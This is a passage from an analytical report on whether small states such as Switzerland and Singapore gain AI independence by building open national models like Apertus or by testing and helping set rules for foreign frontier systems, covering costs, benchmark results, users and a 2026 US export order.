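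The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. That is nearly 700 times as many as the largest SEA-LION 4.8 model needed. At the rental price used earlier for SEA-LION, a little over US$8 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about US$50 million. This is only a rough guide, because CSCS owns its machine and uses a slightly different chip. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge a grant from CSCS for the work on Alps but do not state its value. The estimate excludes the smaller model, experiments and the time of the roughly 100 people listed in the technical report. Still, US$50 million is less than US$6 per Swiss resident, and one ten-thousandth of the cost of the coalition project that Leicht thinks real independence would require.

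Machine time may be harder for Switzerland to spare than money. The 70B run used between 2,048 and 4,096 chips for several months. At its peak it occupied 38% of all the chips in Alps, and about two-thirds of those in the part set aside for machine learning. Other Swiss researchers could have used that time. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledges the debate about this in the Swissinfo article *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026). The project is also short of machine time. Xu and colleagues gave the 70B version of Apertus 1.5 only half the training they had planned, to free the machine for the next model.

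### Results in 2025 and 2026

The first version's best results were on multilingual tests. On XCOPA, which tests commonsense reasoning about cause and effect, the 70B base model beat every other model the team tried, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. It did badly at mathematics. After post-training, it scored 30.8 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 60.3 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 67.8 for Qwen2.5 72B.

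Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. The team pretrained the 8B model further on 4 trillion more tokens and the 70B on 2 trillion more. The new version accepts images and audio as well as text, but answers only in text. It converts an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens and a minute of audio into 2,400. It can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and has an optional thinking mode in which it reasons before answering. *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the announcement by Public AI, the project's official international deployer, describes speech input as still experimental.

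The table shows Xu and colleagues' results for the larger model with thinking turned off. OLMo (from the American institute AI2) and K2-V2 are fully open. Llama and Google's Gemma are open-weight.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 84.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
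| Coding (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.7 |
| Knowledge about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

(K2-V2's very low score for following instructions is out of line with its other results, and may come from running it without thinking.)

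Apertus improved a great deal in ten months, but Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, is ahead of it in every row. So is Gemma 4, with less than half as many parameters. Both also score higher on the Apertus team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. Ibrahim quotes an estimate by Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at the Ticino company Artificialy, that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models at launch. This is only one engineer's estimate, but it looks reasonable, because in July 2026 Apertus still trailed a 19-month-old open-weight model that was not the best available even when it was new.

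Apertus 1.5 70B still lags behind with thinking mode on. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, it scored 21.7%, compared with 78.8% for the thinking version of OLMo 3.1 32B.

The 8B model compares better with its rivals. It follows instructions better than any model of similar size that Xu and colleagues tested, including Qwen3.5 9B, and it is unusually good at Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages. The team recruited bilingual raters from its own members and their professional contacts, who scored translations without knowing which model had produced them. For German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 77%, up from 52% for version 1.0. The European model EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5% and Ministral 3 8B scored zero. Gemma was not in that comparison, but it did much worse than Apertus on an automatic measure.

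On Swiss government texts, the 8B model scored within a point of Gemma 4 31B in every direction between German, French and Italian, the languages of most Swiss official business. It is also much smaller, and so cheaper to run. But the update made the model worse at some languages. On the automatic measure, its score for translating English into Filipino fell from 60.2 to 47.5, and into Tamil from 46.0 to 40.8, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use it as a base for Southeast Asian languages.

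### How much of the gap comes from the data rules

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open developer probably can't use some data, and that this affects performance. The evidence suggests that this explains only part of the gap.

OLMo and K2-V2 are fully open and far ahead in mathematics, so publishing everything does not by itself hold a model back that much. Their results don't show whether restricting the data does, because a fully open dataset can still include pages whose owners have since opted out. But Apertus 1.5 nearly doubled version 1.0's MATH score under much the same data rules. Xu and colleagues gave it more mathematics and code, and added reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had already named the lack of such training as a likely reason for the first version's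 weakness. The first 70B model also seems to have learned too slowly. Results improved when Xu and colleagues doubled its learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

Most of the gap between Apertus and the best fully open models therefore seems to come from training methods, which the team can improve without relaxing its rules. Model size does not explain the gap, since OLMo has fewer than half as many parameters.

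The gap between Apertus and Gemma or the commercial leaders is harder to attribute to particular causes. Those developers have more computing and staff, and they don't disclose all their data. The opt-outs removed a small share of the tokens, but the loss could hurt more than the 8% figure suggests, because newspapers and scientific publishers have good reason to block crawlers and their text is probably better than average. Training the same model with and without the blocked pages would be the clearest test, but at full size it would take another 6 million GPU-hours. Smaller models would need less computing but give a less certain answer.

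### Who uses it, and whether they need it to be open

Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads in the first year. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions, including one from AI Singapore. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may download a model many times without ever using it.

The best-known user is the canton of Ticino. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS say Apertus powers the canton's in-house service for translating sensitive government documents, though Ibrahim, writing some weeks later, says only that the canton has decided to switch to Apertus. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.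 EPFL researchers have used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building medical models.

Other potential users have held back. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers residents' questions from official sources. It found that version 1.5 gives more useful answers and more readily indicates when it lacks information. But the model still lags behind commercial ones in faithfulness, the degree to which the sources support every part of an answer. Liip considers this the most important criterion, and had not used Apertus in any client project by September 2026. It attributed one wrong answer about Zurich's population partly to the search software, which had picked an outdated source.

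Artificialy likes Apertus for translation but says it is not yet as good as other open-weight models at agentic work, meaning tasks that take several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one. The model's training helps explain this. Xu and colleagues left tool-use tasks out of the main reinforcement learning run because the servers hosting the tools were too slow. The released model also cannot call tools in thinking mode.

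Few of these uses depend on full openness. Ticino needs to keep documents confidential, which any open-weight model would allow. Bajour's editor says he values knowing what the newsroom is building on, but it could do much the same work with an open-weight model. Researchers have a stronger need for full openness. AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus because research sometimes requires knowing exactly what data a model learned from. OLMo can also meet that need, although it is weaker on facts about Switzerland.

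Even the advantage in Romansh is a weak argument for pretraining a national model. Xu and colleagues credit it to targeted post-training, which costs far less, and a Swiss team could probably give OLMo much of the same skill. The better arguments are that OLMo's developers might stop releasing models, that Switzerland gains people who know how to build a model, and that some customers may need one that respects opt-outs. These reasons could well justify a cost of something like US$50 million if Apertus stays close to the best fully open models, though it is not yet close in mathematics and coding.

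Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027, according to the project's roadmap. If it catches up with OLMo under the same data rules, those rules will have done little to hold back its performance. The team could also ask Ticino to translate the same documents with Apertus, Gemma and an OLMo adapted to Swiss languages, and have the canton's own translators judge the results blind. The most convincing evidence would be a hospital, bank or regulator that accepted Apertus after rejecting an equally good open-weight model because nobody could say what was in its training data.

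## Do testing and rule-making bring influence or secure access?

Even with SEA-LION and Apertus, Singapore and Switzerland depend on foreign developers for frontier models. Testing AI systems and helping to write rules for them might make that dependence safer, if it makes a small state useful to the governments and companies that control the models. This work is also cheap compared with pretraining. Pong's commentary for RSIS describes small states as "honest brokers" in AI governance, and GovInsider calls Singapore a "neutral bridge".

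*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that a country with competent testers and good relations with both the United States and China could check AI systems and promises for them, and gain a say in the rules. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures, much as drug regulators approve medicines on the basis of trials without knowing exactly how the medicines work. The United States and China can't easily verify each other's AI systems or promises, so both may need a third party whose checks they trust. Tran calls Singapore's approach "selective alignment", which means working with the United States, China and the European Union on separate tasks without joining any bloc.

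Singapore has published many tools and standards. It has had some influence on what companies and governments do, mostly at home and among its neighbours, but has made much less progress in securing access to frontier models.

### Testing applications and drafting standards

Singapore's government launched the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop open-source testing tools. By May 2026 it had more than 250 corporate members, according to the Government of Singapore. One of its products, Project Moonshot, is free software for testing language models and the applications built on them. It combines benchmarking, which scores a system's answers to a fixed set of questions, with red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or false answers.

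The foundation also runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where independent firms test applications that companies are using or plan to use, rather than the underlying models. For example, a hospital chatbot built on a good commercial model may still quote an outdated leaflet or show one patient another's records. A tester can find those faults by using the finished product, without special help from the model's developer. A small state can therefore do a lot of this work without permission from foreign model developers.

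By May 2026 the Sandbox had tested 30 applications in 14 sectors, a small number compared with the 10,000 enterprises the government plans to help adopt AI. Most firms will never take part, so the Sandbox's wider value depends on whether they follow the Starter Kit, a testing guide that draws on lessons from the Sandbox.

Singapore is also helping to draft an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which the government expects to be the first of its kind. ISO standards are voluntary, but one can become a requirement when a regulator cites it or a large buyer writes it into a contract. National standards bodies vote on the final text, so Singapore can't impose its preferences, but whoever writes the draft usually shapes what the others debate.

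In January 2026 Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. Conventus Law gives the example of a customer-service agent that can change customers' details or make a payment by mistake. The framework covers governance within the organisation, technical safeguards, human oversight and help for users. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) says organisations should designate people to oversee their AI systems and apply controls that match each system's risk and autonomy.

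### Who has changed course because of it

Singapore has most influence over companies that operate there. The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk in 2025, and the health ministry and its regulator updated their AI guidelines in 2026. Banks and hospitals need licences from these bodies, so they have good reason to follow guidance even when it is not strictly binding. The government is still assessing whether it needs a general AI law.

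Singapore's clearest influence abroad is on ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance uses the same four headings as the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore first issued in 2019: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Tran adds that industry consortia have used the framework as a template. Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and will chair the association in 2027, so it should have more chances for such influence. But the ASEAN guide is voluntary too, and governments that adopt a text don't always enforce it.

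The evidence that Singapore has changed how frontier developers work is thinner. *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models 'on soil' in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has worked with Singaporean institutions on safety since 2023. One project red-teamed its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. This is useful because safeguards that work in English may fail in Tamil, and a team in San Francisco is less likely to notice. Young and Yeo do not mention any change to Claude that followed. A published account of a fault that Singaporean testers found and Anthropic fixed would be better evidence of influence than another agreement to cooperate.

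### Hosting the conversation

In April 2025 Singapore brought together over 100 AI safety experts from 11 countries. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which groups technical problems under three headings: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are running. It is an agenda for researchers and places no obligation on governments or companies.

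A second meeting in May 2026, with over 100 attendees from 12 countries, covered newer problems such as AI agents. Its supporters included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing. This is good evidence that Singapore can bring Americans and Chinese together. The government says that others have cited the Consensus internationally, but citations don't show that anyone changed their research plans because of it.

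Joint testing goes further than discussion. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists led the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, so no developer had to grant them access. Testing the most capable closed models is harder to arrange.

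Switzerland's claim rests more on diplomacy. It is due to host an international AI summit in Geneva in 2027. A host can influence the agenda, and Tran credits India with using its 2023 G20 presidency to move discussion of AI towards development and inclusion. But a host can't make a large power agree. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

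That same month the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and, where possible, to amend existing laws sector by sector instead of copying the European Union's AI Act. It asked for a draft bill by the end of 2026. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU will have to follow the AI Act anyway, and Switzerland has no vote on it. Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026* describes a more ambitious idea from Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, that Switzerland could become an international verifier that certifies AI systems. Its neutrality might help, but a verifier needs developers to give it access to their systems, and Singapore has already had difficulty getting that access.

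### Mythos and the tester without a model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. The company gave it only to selected partners, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Ngui, Wee and Li (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase was one of these partners and that four other large American banks had access or were testing the model.

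MDDI (2026) told Parliament on 5 May that Singapore's government had no access to the model and knew of no local bank that did. "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves", the ministry said. It relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence and conversations with developers and with partners who had access. This seriously weakens the idea that testing earns access, because a government can't test a closed model until it has access. Before then, it can offer at most a reputation for having tested other models well.

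The ministry did not think the gap was disastrous. It said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was more widely available, already had comparable cyber capabilities, and that open models would probably catch up within months. If so, Singapore missed only a head start. But a few months matter a good deal to a bank whose attackers may gain the same capabilities in that time.

On 12 June Singapore's media and technology regulator signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways to get access to frontier models for testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Microsoft is not a leading developer of frontier models, but it sells OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. It has also signed similar agreements with British and American government testers. An agreement to explore access is a start, but it suggests that Singapore did not yet have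 the access it needed.

An agreement with Anthropic followed on 14 October, covering safety testing, research on AI's economic effects, and use by businesses and government. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said it does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release. Any organisation can apply to the company's verification programme for cybersecurity work (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Sellitto also promised to share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

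Singapore's agreement was not unique. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity* describes one that Anthropic signed with South Korea's science ministry when it opened an office in Seoul, covering tests in Korean and information on cyber threats. Anthropic's executives praised Singapore's record in testing, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity. But companies tend to praise governments when they open an office, and Singapore is also an excellent market. Koh reports that Singapore uses Claude nearly six times as much as expected for its population, or about as much as an average country of roughly 35 million people. More than 1,500 officers at its government technology agency use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Heavy use makes Singapore a more valuable customer, but it also means Singapore would lose more if its access were cut off.

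### The June 2026 withdrawal

The same day that Singapore signed with Microsoft, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Washington did not publish the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

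Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners". These were more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). General access to both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The immediate harm in Singapore and Switzerland was probably small. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only two days before the order, and IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) judged it unlikely that any European company had yet built its business around either model. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available, according to *The Fable Ban Explained* by Friedrich, a consultant. A Zurich firm that needed a replacement would have done much better with one of these than with Apertus.

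ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) observed that the precedent worried people abroad more. A longer order covering several developers would do far more damage. In Singapore's Parliament, Kenneth Tiong asked how the government would secure access against further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it could accept being. MDDI (2026) began its reply by calling access "helpful for specific use cases", such as advanced research, a modest description given Singapore's plans for adopting AI.

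No agreement between Singapore and a developer could have prevented the withdrawal, because the developer was obeying an order. This is also a problem for Leicht's proposal that countries negotiate supply agreements with developers, because the American government would have to be a party or at least promise not to interfere. Anthropic says it is working to run its frontier models on computers in Singapore, or "on soil". That could help with rules about where data may go, but an order like June's would still apply because it was based on the user's nationality, not the computer's location.

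### Whether chips, capital or alliances do better

Tran's case studies give some support to the rival view that hard assets count for more than trust. When the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China, South Korea, positioned between the two rivals, obtained the waivers it needed for Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their Chinese factories. But South Korea is an American ally and, by Tran's figures, makes over 60% of the world's memory chips. Singapore's testing services are much easier to do without. Even the Korean waivers looked fragile by mid-2025, when the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage.

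American chip rules have also taken alliances into account. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 partners the freest access to advanced AI chips. The list included South Korea but not Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates or Estonia, although Estonia belongs to NATO and hosts its cyber defence centre. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but it is still the closest thing to an official American ranking of which countries could be trusted with AI hardware. Singapore's testing record and Estonia's cyber expertise were not enough to place them in the top group.

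Estonia has one form of influence that Singapore and Switzerland lack, a vote on EU law. Its reputation for digital government has also attracted OpenAI, which agreed in 2025 to provide a version of ChatGPT for Estonia's secondary schools. That is a good deal for a country of 1.4 million people, but it does not protect Estonia against an export order.

The United Arab Emirates has gained more through investment. In November 2025, after the country had committed large sums to American AI, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42. But access to chips does not guarantee access to models, and the June order made no known exception for Emiratis, or for South Koreans and other allies.

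Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has also invested in Anthropic, first in September 2025 and again in February 2026, when it led a US$30 billion funding round. Less than three months later, the government still had no access to Mythos. GIC invests to earn a return and may never have asked for access on the government's behalf, so this isn't a full test of what capital can buy, but it does show that a large investment brings no automatic right to use a restricted model. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* reports an investment in the other direction, a commitment by OpenAI of more than S$300 million to applied AI and training in Singapore. The lab gives OpenAI a reason to keep supplying Singapore, but OpenAI has to obey American export orders too.

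Chips, capital and alliances have a better record than testing at securing hardware. But nothing has yet protected a foreign country's access to models from an American security order, partly because nobody outside Washington knows what would count as protection. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has no coherent legal standard for when to issue such orders. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models in August but did not publish it.

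Testing would have its best chance of securing access if Washington published its conditions. If it let foreign users keep using a restricted model provided that somebody checked their identity, guarded against theft and reported misuse, Singapore's testers could certify that these conditions were met. At present, they could do all of this well and still not know whether it affected access.

### What would settle the dispute

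If the next American restriction treats some foreign countries differently from others, the differences will help show what secures access. Exemptions for South Korea and the Emirates but not Singapore would support the view that hard assets determine access. An exemption for Singapore alone would be harder to interpret, because Singapore has investments and data centres as well as testers. Washington's stated reasons would then help explain the decision, as would its treatment of Switzerland, which has a reputation for neutrality but has not offered Washington comparable testing work.

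Contracts would be useful evidence too. An agreement that gave Singapore's testers a model before release, or guaranteed notice before a cut-off, would show that a developer was willing to give up something for the relationship. The evidence would be stronger if countries that had invested more but tested less had failed to get the same terms. Signs of influence on rule-making would be a developer delaying or changing a model because of what Singaporean testers found, or a foreign regulator making ISO/IEC 42119-8 compulsory once it is finished.
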